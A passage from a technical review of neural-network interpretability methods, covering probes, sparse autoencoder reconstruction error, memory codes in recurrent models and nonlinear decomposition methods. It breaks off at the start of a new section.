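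They also used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to finish sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned it with the two smaller trained models, although less accurately. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

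The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every step, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only on the fully trained model. Simpler maps become sufficient as training proceeds, which suggests that training organises the relevant information. This also makes comparing a trained network with an untrained one, using the same kind of map, more informative than either score alone.

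Sutter and colleagues say this pattern makes them lean towards a linear explanation of the task, but they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Trained maps of every type reached only about 50 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first of the four vectors and then computes the answer in one step. The information was apparently present in the hidden states, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs produced the same one. A nonlinear map trained on 1,000 examples fitted more than 99 per cent of them, but one trained on 1.28 million never exceeded 55 per cent, even on its training data. The researchers conclude that the map was too small to hold the lookup table that the proof describes.

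The maps for the language models also had low accuracy when the training and test sentences had no names in common, although they worked on new sentences that used familiar names. A held-out test can therefore be too easy if its examples only recombine familiar parts.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss nonlinear codes, while those who allow any map can confirm almost any hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled limit on how complex the map should be. Researchers who study probes faced the same trade-off and proposed several remedies, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but never agreed on one.

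### Linear probes on random features

Restricting the test to linear methods doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that wide networks with random weights can pass linear probes. Each unit computes an arbitrary curved function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough different curves can approximate almost any smooth function, including the property the probe is meant to detect. Training the probe finds the weights for this sum, and the network supplies only the different curves.

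Recurrent networks have this problem too. In a linear recurrence with 1,024 units and random weights, the vectors for all 270 pairings of 30 tokens and nine ages would almost certainly be linearly independent. A linear probe could then, in principle, recover every token of a nine-token sequence from the untrained network. The near-perfect probe scores on the largest GRUs are therefore weaker evidence of a learned linear code than the results of the subspace swaps, which depend on the trained decoder.

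Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the regression in the opposite direction as well. A probe predicts the factors $z$ from the activation $f$, while reverse predictivity measures how well a linear map predicts the activation from the factors:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E} f \rVert^2}$$

The matrix $W$ and the constant $\mu$ minimize the error, so the score is the share of the activation's variance that is linear in the factors. If the factors account for a variance of 1 and everything else in the activation for a variance of 4, the score is 0.2. A probe can still be perfect, because its output need not depend on everything else in the activation.

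The measure was tested in a simulation with two factors, drawn at random from a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turned the factors into an input, and a two-layer network turned the input into features. Some networks kept their random weights, and others were trained to output the factors through a linear readout. The results below are for 1,024 units.

| Network | Linear probe (R²) | Reverse predictivity |
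|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random weights | Near 1 | About 0.2 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights, and a readout needs large weights to recover a factor from a direction with little variance. A factor stored at a tenth of the size needs weights ten times as large, so the penalty pushes the network to give the factors more of its variance. In the network trained with weight decay, the two largest principal components held 99.57 per cent of the variance, compared with about 25 per cent in the random network. A probe can't distinguish these networks at this width, and it could barely distinguish them at a width of about 100.

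A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Two factors can fill at most two dimensions, so the score can't exceed the share of variance in the two largest principal components. In general,

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances of the principal components in descending order and $r$ is the number of dimensions that the factors themselves span. Kutluozen and colleagues applied this to the pretrained image model DINOv3, using drawings of people and animals in known positions. Linear probes explained 88 per cent of the variance in the positions. In one of two drawing styles, reverse predictivity was 0.21 out of a possible 0.61, or about a third of the maximum, compared with a twentieth for the same model with random weights. Larger versions of the model had better probe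 scores but lower reverse predictivity, presumably because they represent more things besides position.

A network that stores every feature linearly can therefore still score low, since each of many features may take up only a small share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues add that a network can also score low when it encodes a factor faithfully along a curve. For example, if a network places compass headings evenly around a circle and the factor is the angle from −180 to 180 degrees, reverse predictivity is only $3/\pi^2$, or about 0.30. If the factors are instead the sine and cosine of that angle, reverse predictivity is 1. The result depends on the choice of variables, as it did for the Othello probes.

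The magnitude code shows the opposite pattern. In the toy memory of three tokens, each a or b, the state is an exact weighted sum of three yes-or-no indicators, each recording whether one position holds an a. Reverse predictivity is therefore 1. But a linear readout explains only 84 per cent of the variance in the first indicator, 13 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in the third. This memory meets Kutluozen and colleagues' formal definition of a "linear world model", which they describe as stricter than linear decodability. The definition should also require the factors' directions to be independent.

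Zhang and McCoy's additive fits were in effect reverse regressions, predicting hidden states from tokens and positions. They succeeded on GRUs where some linear probes did poorly. Reporting regressions in both directions would reveal such cases, but neither direction tests whether the network uses the information it stores.

### Seven checks for a recurrent network

These results suggest an order for testing whether a recurrent network has a nonlinear code. The early checks establish that the failure of linear methods is informative, and the later checks establish the same for the success of a nonlinear method.

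| Check | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The network performs the task | There is a mechanism to explain | Any successful alignment comes from the method |
| Linear interventions work | The network uses linear subspaces, so a nonlinear hypothesis may be unnecessary | The code is not linear, or the search missed it |
| The same linear search works on a control network known to be linear | A failure on the original network is evidence about its code | A failure on the original network is uninformative |
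| A nonlinear hypothesis with few parameters predicts the effects of edits | The decoder responds to changes of the proposed form | The hypothesis is wrong, or its formula is too rigid |
| Accuracy collapses when the researcher removes the hypothesis's key term | The success depends on that term | The rest of the formula was enough, so the hypothesis has no special support |
| The method does much worse on an untrained network | Training produced the structure | The structure comes from the architecture or the method |
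| The method works on unseen inputs, including unseen pairings of familiar parts | The formula captures a general rule | The method may have memorised its training examples |

The check on an untrained GRU needs some care because the network can't repeat a sequence, so an edit to its state has no correct output to change. A researcher could still test whether the edit produces the target sequence, as Sutter and colleagues did with their random models. A fairer comparison would leave the encoder's weights random, train only a new decoder to repeat sequences from its states, and then apply the edit. If the edit worked as well there as in the trained network, training the encoder would not be the source of the structure.

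### How well the magnitude code passes

For the 64-unit network, four of the seven results support a magnitude code. The network performs the task, linear swaps fail on it, the linear search works on a control of the same size, and an edit based on scale succeeds. The checks on the key term and on unseen inputs are incomplete, and Csordás and colleagues don't report a run on an untrained network.

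The first of these results rules out what happened in the small Pythia models, where the alignment succeeded even though the model failed at the task. The scale edit also works less often than the network repeats sequences correctly, so there is no sign that the edit added an ability the network lacked. However, one probe did slightly better than the network. At 48 units, a newly trained GRU decoder read 97 per cent of sequences from the hidden states, while the network itself repeated 95 per cent correctly.

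The design of the control networks, the GRUs trained without output feedback, does not guarantee a linear code. The evidence that they have one at 64 units is that swapping pairs works on them and a linear probe decodes most of their sequences. A hand-built network with separate coordinates for each position would be a cleaner control. It would also show whether the search can succeed in 48 dimensions, where it mostly failed on the control networks too.

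Csordás and colleagues also leave out the opposite control. The toy model is built to store sequences by scale, so running both the linear search and the scale edit on it would show what results to expect when the hypothesis is true. They report only that the toy model learns the task.

The parameter counts don't support the objection that the scale edit succeeds because it is more flexible than the linear search. A rotation of 64 coordinates has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 free parameters, and the linear search also learns which coordinates belong to which position. The scale edit has 2,176 parameters. At 1,024 units, the edit has 34,816 parameters and the rotation has 523,776. The linear search fails on the small networks and succeeds on the large ones.

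Parameter count is a crude measure of flexibility, though. It doesn't reflect that the scale edit receives the identities of the old and new tokens, while a subspace swap receives only two hidden states. Testing the edit on networks with another code is a better guide. By that standard, the scale edit is informative at 64 units but hardly at all in the largest networks.

The peeling probe deserves more suspicion, because some of its success may come from its own computing power. It uses a two-layer nonlinear network to identify the largest remaining token at each step, up to nine times per sequence. At 48 units it decoded 76 per cent of sequences from the networks without feedback, compared with 31 per cent for a linear probe, even though the scale edit mostly failed on those networks.

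Accuracy fell sharply when Csordás and colleagues removed the key term, but they had fixed two parameters at once, and the formula still changed linearly with position. Their test shows that a learned dependence on position is necessary. To isolate magnitude, they could have given all coordinates the same scale, as Momeni and colleagues later did for an LSTM, and then removed only the change in that scale.

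The clearest omission is a run on an untrained network. It would show how much of the additive structure comes from the GRU's update rule, which blends old content with new at every step whatever the weights are. With small random weights and no biases, the gates stay near 0.5, so the newest token should dominate the state. The trained networks have the opposite order, which suggests that training sets the scales even if the architecture encourages a sum. The networks without feedback partly substitute for the missing run, because they show that the edit does not succeed on every GRU. But they are also trained, and may have learned to avoid a structure that random networks have.

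Csordás and colleagues tested their interventions on sequences that did not occur in training, but these still consisted of familiar tokens in familiar positions, much like the new sentences with familiar names on which the Pythia maps succeeded. A harder test would exclude every training example with, for instance, d in fifth place, and then use the edit to put d there. A table of memorised edits would have no entry for d in fifth place, but the magnitude hypothesis predicts the right edit without any new parameters, because the edit is d's vector multiplied by the scale for the fifth position.

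## What linear decompositions leave unexplained in large models

The clearest magnitude codes come from networks with 48 or 64 units, while GRUs with 1,024 units trained on the same task stored each position in its own subspace. Large language models have thousands of dimensions per layer and far more to store, so neither result is strong evidence about them. Two obvious places to look for nonlinear codes at that size are the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct and the memory of large recurrent language models, which has a fixed size, as a GRU's does.

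### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error $e(h) = h - \hat h$, the difference between an activation and its SAE reconstruction. They used public SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give their fit for the share of variance that a dictionary of $N$ atoms leaves unexplained:

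$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

This is about 31 per cent for dictionaries of 16,000 atoms, 25 per cent for 131,000 and 22 per cent for a million. The curve levels off at 18.6 per cent when extrapolated to dictionaries larger than those measured.

Part of the error may be features that the dictionary is too small to include. Suppose an SAE has learned the direction for "dog" in the earlier example but not the perpendicular direction for "French". Its error is then the French component of the activation, which a linear map can compute by taking the dot product with the French direction and multiplying that direction by the result. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error, plus a constant, and split the error in two:

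$$e(h) = \underbrace{Bh + c}_{\text{linearly predictable}} + \underbrace{n(h)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The researchers fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They summarise this as about half, but Shi and colleagues point out that the score is an average over coordinates. This average can differ from the share of the total error that the map explains, because some coordinates vary much more than others.

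As the dictionary grows with the number of active atoms held fixed, the predictable part of the error shrinks in the middle layers, while the remainder stays at a nearly constant share of the activation's variance. Larger SAEs therefore make smaller errors, but the remainder makes up more of each error. The pattern also holds for individual tokens, and large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. In the other layers the researchers examined, however, the remainder shrank somewhat as the dictionary grew. It also shrinks when more atoms may be active at once.

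To measure how the error affects the model's predictions, Engels and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, the predictable part perhaps slightly more. The model's predictions are therefore worse without the remainder.

They also trained one new SAE on the predictable part of a dictionary's error and another on the remainder. The SAE for the remainder left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its atoms scored about five points lower on an automated test of interpretability. This suggests that the remainder contains fewer ordinary features that the first SAE missed, but the differences are small.

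### Why the remainder need not be nonlinear features

The split shows only that the remainder of the error is a nonlinear function of the activation. An SAE's encoder is itself nonlinear and can make nonlinear errors even on a perfectly linear code, so the remainder does not measure the share of a model's features that are nonlinear.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their sum is the activation (0.173, 0.3). The SAE in the example has a perfect dictionary, with one atom for each true direction. Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom and gets 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the ReLU sets the −0.3 to zero. The SAE therefore has one active feature, at strength 0.3, and reconstructs (0, 0.3). This loses two of the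 three features and a quarter of the activation's squared length.

No linear map can predict this error exactly. When only one feature is active, the SAE makes no error, so the map would have to output zero along all three feature directions. Those directions span the plane, so the map would output zero everywhere. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs of this simple type generally fail to recover the true features unless the features are so rare that they almost never occur together. The encoder in these SAEs has no bias and reuses the decoder's weights, so trained SAEs may do better than the example.

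Engels and colleagues explain the remainder similarly. They model the error as the sum of features missing from the dictionary, a dense component that no sparse dictionary can capture, and "introduced" error, which comes from the SAE's errors on the features it has learned. They suggest that the linear map accounts for most of the first two and that the remainder is mostly introduced error.

To check this, they needed activations with known features, so they treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations. They removed some atoms from the SAE, then added noise to its input to imitate the dense component and noise to its output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the two components correlated with the noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The method did not work on sums of random vectors, however, so it depends on real activations resembling SAE reconstructions.

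If their account is right, the remainder isn't the best place to look for nonlinear features. They list the nonlinear codes of Csordás and colleagues as one thing the dense component might contain, and expect most of that component to end up in the linearly predictable part. The size of the remainder is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much of a model is nonlinear.

When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a search for a better combination of atoms, the total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent and the remainder hardly changed, so a poor encoder is not the whole explanation. But the search still had to describe each activation with a few atoms from the same imperfect dictionary, and any rule for choosing those atoms is a nonlinear function of the activation.

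Other experiments show that SAEs can do badly even when the code is linear. Shi and colleagues describe one in which researchers generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 atoms. Two common types explained about 67 per cent of the variance and closely matched only three of the directions. The unexplained third could not have been nonlinear features, because the data had none. In a transformer trained on chess games, linear probes recovered the board with a score of 0.98, while the best SAEs scored 0.85. The synthetic data was probably harder than real activations, but the chess model is a trained network. Curved features can also add to the error when an SAE spreads them over many atoms.

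### Later evidence on the split

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and less of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the predictable part consists largely of features missing from the dictionary, since an SAE for a narrow subject has more atoms for that subject's features.

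*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) suggests a different explanation for the remainder, that some features add linearly but cannot be read linearly. The toy magnitude code has this property, as does any code in which one feature can be identified only after subtracting another. If so, the remainder would be more relevant to recurrent networks, but this is a hypothesis about what standard SAEs miss, and introduced error explains the same measurements.

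The share of variance is also a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour an SAE misses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a proprietary model in which researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two components, the smaller of which had only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When the researchers swapped the smaller component between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped the larger one. So a nonlinear code could account for little of the variance and still strongly affect the model's behaviour, or the reverse.

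### Gates that depend on the input

Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV have no need to keep every earlier token available for attention. They summarise the text in a state of fixed size. Mamba belongs to the state-space family, whose early members used a fixed linear recurrence. In Mamba, the matrices change with the input:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} A_j\Big) B_i x_i$$

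The product runs from the latest matrix back to the earliest. For each token, the model computes a step size $\Delta_t$, and a coordinate of the state keeps a fraction $e^{a\Delta_t}$ of its old value, where $a$ is a learned negative number. From token $i$ to token $t$, the fraction kept is $e^{a(\Delta_{i+1} + \dots + \Delta_t)}$, so each step size acts like the amount of time that passes with that token.

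A coordinate with $a = -1$ keeps $e^{-0.3}$, or 74 per cent, of its value over the next three tokens if each has a step size of 0.1. If one of the three has a step size of 2 instead, the coordinate keeps 11 per cent. An input's contribution therefore depends on the tokens that follow it as well as its age, so the spirals that Sharma and colleagues found in linear networks need not appear.

A Mamba layer departs from linearity less than a GRU does. It computes its step sizes from its current input rather than its previous state, so given the inputs to the other steps, its state is an exact sum with a separate term for each token. In a GRU, the gates and the candidate state both depend on the previous state. This difference shrinks in a model with many layers, because the input to a later layer already contains information about earlier tokens.

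Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 language models, has a matrix for its state and uses a different update:

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $k_t$ is a key, $v_t$ is the value to store under it, $\alpha_t$ is a forget gate and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the write. The layer multiplies the whole state by $\alpha_t$, erases some of what was stored under the current key, and writes the new value there. It reads the state by multiplying it by a query vector. If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, a query equal to one key returns only the value stored under that key.

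### Interpreting large recurrent models

Researchers first tested whether methods designed for transformers work on these models at all. *Towards Universality* (2024) used SAEs to compare a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with Pythia, a transformer of 160 million. Their layers don't match one to one, because each Mamba block replaces both attention and an MLP, and the Mamba model has twice as many layers. Others have adapted steering vectors, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to models such as Mamba and RWKV, with varying success according to Barez and colleagues.

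*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that Mamba groups its features in a highly structured way that is specific to its architecture. But it compares a Mamba SAE with 12,288 atoms to a Pythia SAE with 32,768. The paper acknowledges this confound and argues that the grouping in Mamba is too distinctive to result from the difference in dictionary size. A comparison using SAEs of equal size would be more convincing, because larger dictionaries often split one feature into several.

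These comparisons use a layer's output vectors, not its memory state. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) decomposed the state itself by training an SAE on matrix states from the smallest Qwen3.5 model he studied, which has 0.8 billion parameters. Each atom is the product of two vectors, the same form as the model's writes $k_t v_t^\top$, so one atom can replace one write.

At positions where a learned atom was active, Young replaced the model's write with that atom, replaced it with a random atom, or deleted it. He then let the model continue and measured how far its predictions moved from the original ones. Substituting the learned atom changed the predictions less than deleting the write did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the learned atom, 1.09 with the write deleted and 2.02 with a random atom.

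This is good evidence that the atoms capture something about the writes but don't reproduce them. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the atom was about 2, not far below the 2.6 to 2.8 for deletion. The success rate counts any improvement over deletion, however small. One atom pointed in an almost completely different direction from the model's writes, yet at its usual small size it did better than deletion 93 per cent of the time. When Young enlarged it to the size of a normal write, it did 13 times as much damage as deletion.

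He also derived a formula for how a small addition to the state changes the score of a possible next token. It multiplies the share of the addition that survives the forget gates, the addition's match with the query that reads the state, and its match with the token's output vector. With no fitted parameters, the formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the measured changes for a typical atom among the eight he tested. It works best when later keys are nearly perpendicular to the addition, because later writes then don't erase the addition.

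Young then used the formula to steer generation. He chose tokens the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote the direction for each into three consecutive positions at three times the size of a normal write. The tokens appeared in every continuation, up from a third.

Only some of the results hold in other models. In Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, replacing writes with learned atoms worked better than deleting them at 88 per cent of positions, but the formula for token scores and the edits to generated text failed. In Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, replacing writes worked no better than chance. The atoms also match the writes less closely in larger models. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, fell from 0.26 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.09 at 27 billion.

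Input-dependent forgetting may be one reason, because the SAE learns from the whole state and a forget gate makes the writes in it fade by different amounts. In a DeltaNet model without a forget gate, the median similarity reached 0.997, although this was the best result from several sparsity settings and the models differ in other ways too. Two SAEs trained from different random starting points shared fewer than 1 per cent of their atoms, so individual atoms are not reliable units of the model's memory.

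Looped transformers are recurrent in another sense. They apply the same layers several times, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. Their hidden states evolve over passes instead of tokens, so fixed-point analysis applies naturally, and a probe trained on one pass may fail on the next even if the information is still there. Unlike a recurrent neural network, a looped transformer doesn't have to hold the sequence in a single vector, because attention can look up earlier tokens on every pass.

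### Could large models use magnitude codes?

The main argument for expecting nonlinear codes in large models comes from Csordás and colleagues, who argued that limited space favours them. This argument seems stronger for recurrent language models than for transformers. Each state matrix in Young's main experiment is 128 by 128, so it has room for at most 128 perpendicular keys, while his passages were 1,024 tokens long. The layer therefore has to let writes overlap or forget some of them. But forgetting is an easy way to free space without a nonlinear code, and the 64-unit GRUs trained without output feedback learned a linear code despite their small state.

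The update rule of Gated DeltaNet would also allow such a code. Suppose that three tokens in a row use the same key, that nothing fades ($\alpha = 1$) and that $\beta = 0.6$. Each new write leaves 40 per cent of what the layer had stored under that key, so after three tokens it holds

$$0.6\,v_3 + 0.24\,v_2 + 0.096\,v_1$$

Each value is 0.4 times the size of the next, the same ratio as in the toy model of Csordás and colleagues, but here the newest token has the largest value. A decoder could recover the tokens one at a time in reverse order. The layer can therefore represent a magnitude code, but training may not produce one, since it could just as well give the three tokens different keys.

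Language models also receive their own outputs as inputs, the condition under which the small GRUs learned to store order by magnitude. Copying a passage requires the tokens one after another, so ordered access would be enough. This too is an argument from similarity, and the similarity is limited because copying was all the GRUs did but is a small part of what a language model does.

Normalisation layers are a weak argument against magnitude codes, because the codes can survive them. The need for random access is a stronger argument, since a magnitude code allows only ordered access. Gated DeltaNet's keys and queries provide direct access, so the model would gain little from using peeling as its general form of storage, though it might still use peeling for short runs of tokens.

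There is little experimental evidence against magnitude codes. In Young's steering experiment, larger writes made the chosen token more likely, as expected if size represents strength. If size encoded order, a larger write should also change the token's place in the sequence. But Young chose those directions because they promote particular tokens, and he did not test whether the state records order. Size and position correlate only weakly in five transformer attention heads, which is also evidence against a magnitude code, but only for those heads.

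Lee and colleagues' table of evidence includes no large recurrent models, but these models may still use such codes, which the usual methods could easily miss. Barez and colleagues still list as open questions how recurrent states store and update information and whether they use superposition.

The toy model showed that an SAE can reconstruct a magnitude code without error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the atoms can be arbitrary even when the data consist of a single direction $v$ whose strength varies. For example, two atoms of length 1 that lie 60 degrees to either side of $v$ add up to $v$, so an SAE that gives both a coefficient of 3 reconstructs $3v$ without error, although neither atom points along $v$. Another such pair, tilted in a different plane, works equally well. The paper proves that infinitely many SAEs have zero error on such data, and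 that the atoms of two of them can be almost perpendicular to each other.

A more direct test would be to edit a recurrent language model's state while it copies random tokens. If the model stores order by magnitude, replacing the same token at two positions should require edits that point in the same direction but differ in length. If it gives each position its own key, the two edits should be stored under different keys, and a query for one key should barely retrieve the edit stored under the other.

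## Decomposition methods that relax the linear assumptions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, and that one linear map followed by a simple cut-off can find the coefficients. Several newer methods drop one or both of these assumptions, but each replaces them with others. The toy magnitude code, which stores the sequence b, a, b as 1.16b + 0.4a, is a useful test for these methods because we know its structure. Below, we apply them to this code using our own derivations, not published experiments.

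### What each encoder can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the design of an SAE's encoder determines which concepts the SAE can find. It defines an atom's receptive field as the set of activations for which the atom is active. With a ReLU encoder, atom $i$ is active when $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$, so its receptive field is the half-space on one side of a flat boundary. Such an atom can respond to one concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

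Another common design, the TopK SAE, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Whether an atom is active therefore depends on the other atoms' coefficients, so the atoms' receptive fields are more flexible and can separate concepts by angle. But the TopK SAE uses the same number of atoms for every input, which suits the data only if every concept occupies the same number of dimensions.

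To test the argument, the researchers generated clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate a cluster from the rest if it was far from the origin, but not if it was near. They scored each atom by F1, which is 1 when an atom is active for every point in a cluster and for no other points. The best ReLU atoms scored 1 on a distant cluster and at most about 0.5 on a near one.

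They also designed an SAE that measures distances instead of dot products. It gives each atom a prototype, a point $W_i$ in activation space, and computes

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \lVert x - W_i \rVert^2\big)$$

Sparsemax turns the scores into coefficients that add up to 1, with exactly zero for the more distant prototypes. This SAE, called SpaDE, scored 1 on both clusters. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best atoms also picked out parts of speech perfectly.

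Hindupur and colleagues cite the onion representation as a reason to expect concepts that differ in magnitude, but SpaDE would not decode one efficiently. Each SpaDE atom is active in a single convex region, so it covers one unbroken interval on the line that contains the eight three-token memories of a and b. The memories with a in position 2 form two separate groups on that line, so SpaDE would need at least two atoms for position 2, and four for position 3. It would need 256 for the last position in a nine-token sequence. SpaDE's success on the clusters also depends on each point belonging to only one concept, but a hidden state in the repeat task contains several tokens at once.

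### Extracting one atom at a time

Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, keeps the assumption that activations are sums of directions but doesn't try to read all the coefficients at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* builds it into the encoder of an SAE, which works as follows:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder, $r = x$.
2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every atom and choose the atom $d$ with the largest result.
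3. Record $d \cdot r$ as a contribution to that atom's coefficient.
4. Subtract $(d \cdot r)\,d$ from the remainder and return to step 2, for a set number of steps.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom $d$ just chosen, because $d \cdot (r - (d \cdot r)d) = d \cdot r - d \cdot r = 0$ when $d$ has length 1. Each step is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends on earlier choices, so the encoder as a whole is nonlinear.

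Cui and colleagues' example of three overlapping features, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, shows the advantage of matching pursuit. An ordinary encoder finds only the first feature. Matching pursuit selects the first with a coefficient of 0.3, after which the second has a reading of 0.15 and is selected next. These two steps leave a sixteenth of the activation's squared length unexplained, compared with a quarter for the ordinary encoder. With more steps the error goes to zero, but the coefficients approach 0.4, 0.2 and 0 instead of the true strengths, so a perfect reconstruction with the correct atoms can still give the wrong feature strengths.

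The procedure resembles the peeling decoder for magnitude codes, but the two subtract different amounts. For the memory 1.16b + 0.4a, with perpendicular token vectors of length 1, we can derive what each would do:

| Step | Peeling removes | Peeling leaves | Matching pursuit removes | Matching pursuit leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × b | 0.16b + 0.4a | 1.16 × b | 0.4a |
| 2 | 0.4 × a | 0.16b | 0.4 × a | Nothing |
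| 3 | 0.16 × b | Nothing | | |

Matching pursuit removes everything along b in one step, so it finds b only once. A researcher who doesn't know the scales could not tell from the coefficient that b occurred twice.

The method does recover part of the order. When the ratio between successive scales is below 0.5, a token's total coefficient is always larger than that of any token that first appeared later. Matching pursuit therefore selects the tokens in order of first appearance, and if none repeats, it recovers the whole sequence without knowing the scales. But about three-quarters of random nine-token sequences drawn from 30 symbols contain a repeat.

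*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests the method mainly on hierarchies, in which general concepts have more specific ones beneath them. In artificial data with 11 parent concepts and nine child concepts, two ordinary SAEs partly merged children with their parents. A third design kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Only the matching-pursuit SAE preserved both the separation between levels and the relations between siblings, as long as the concepts within a level did not overlap too much.

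On four pretrained vision models, this SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs did with the same number of active atoms. On models trained with both images and captions, it found more atoms that respond to a concept whether it appears in an image or a caption, while ordinary SAEs tended to learn separate atoms for each.

The paper treats this extra variance as indirect evidence for features that no linear map can read. But a sequential encoder also does more computation, so it should reconstruct better even if every feature is linearly readable. In the language-model SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied, a better search for atoms hardly reduced the error, though the dictionaries were already trained. Training the dictionary together with the sequential encoder may achieve more. However, the method never revises an early choice, and it assumes that features separate by level, which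 may not suit concepts without a hierarchy.

### Quadratic latents for curved features

A bilinear autoencoder drops the assumption that a basic unit is a direction. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use units that respond to products of pairs of coordinates. Each unit, or latent, computes

$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x$$

where $W_i$ is a learned matrix that gives a weight to every pair. The autoencoder then uses the same matrices to reconstruct the table of all pairwise products, $xx^\top$, instead of $x$ itself. For an activation with 1,000 coordinates this table has a million entries, so the researchers rearrange the formula for the error to avoid writing the table out. A further penalty encourages each latent to be active on only a few inputs.

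The simplest latent squares a single dot product, $(w \cdot x)^2$. For the weekday circle, adding two of these with perpendicular directions along the two axes gives $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which equals 1 for every day. One latent is therefore enough to detect that the activation contains a weekday, and its matrix identifies the plane of the circle. Because the latent's value is the same for every day, a researcher finds the day by projecting the activation onto the plane and checking its position there.

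Bhalla and colleagues had to group the atoms of a trained SAE by their joint activity to find such planes. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, instead learn the grouping during training, using composite latents that each combine a few squared dot products. They compared these with latents restricted to one square and with unrestricted quadratic latents, using activations from a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. The unrestricted latents reconstructed the activations best and the single-square latents worst. This ranking is limited evidence for curved features, because the less restricted latents include the more restricted ones as special cases and so have more freedom to fit the data.

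The shapes of the composite latents are better evidence. Five dimensions captured most of them well. Many were close to one-dimensional, and a smaller number had more complicated shapes. One latent responds to years, and another to references to the United States, with small clusters around the separate tokens in "U.S.". These examples show what the method can find, but the researchers chose them by hand.

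Autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty shared 15 to 50 per cent of their individual latents. When the penalties were similar, though, the spaces spanned by their full sets of latents were over 90 per cent similar. The full set is therefore more reliable than any single latent, much as Bhalla and colleagues found for the atoms covering a shape.

Reconstructing products also loses the activation's sign. Since $(-x)(-x)^\top = xx^\top$, every latent has the same value for $x$ and $-x$. The researchers present this as an advantage when a concept occupies both ends of a direction, but it is a drawback when the ends have different meanings.

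Quadratic latents don't help with the magnitude code either. Along the line of eight memories, a quadratic latent is a quadratic function of the coefficient of a, so it can cross a threshold at most twice. Positions 2 and 3 both need more crossings than that. The best quadratic latents for these positions do no better than a linear probe.

Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the model uses these shapes. They say the geometry can be read from weights alone, but these are the weights of an autoencoder trained on activations, not those of the language model.

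### Separating what the context predicts

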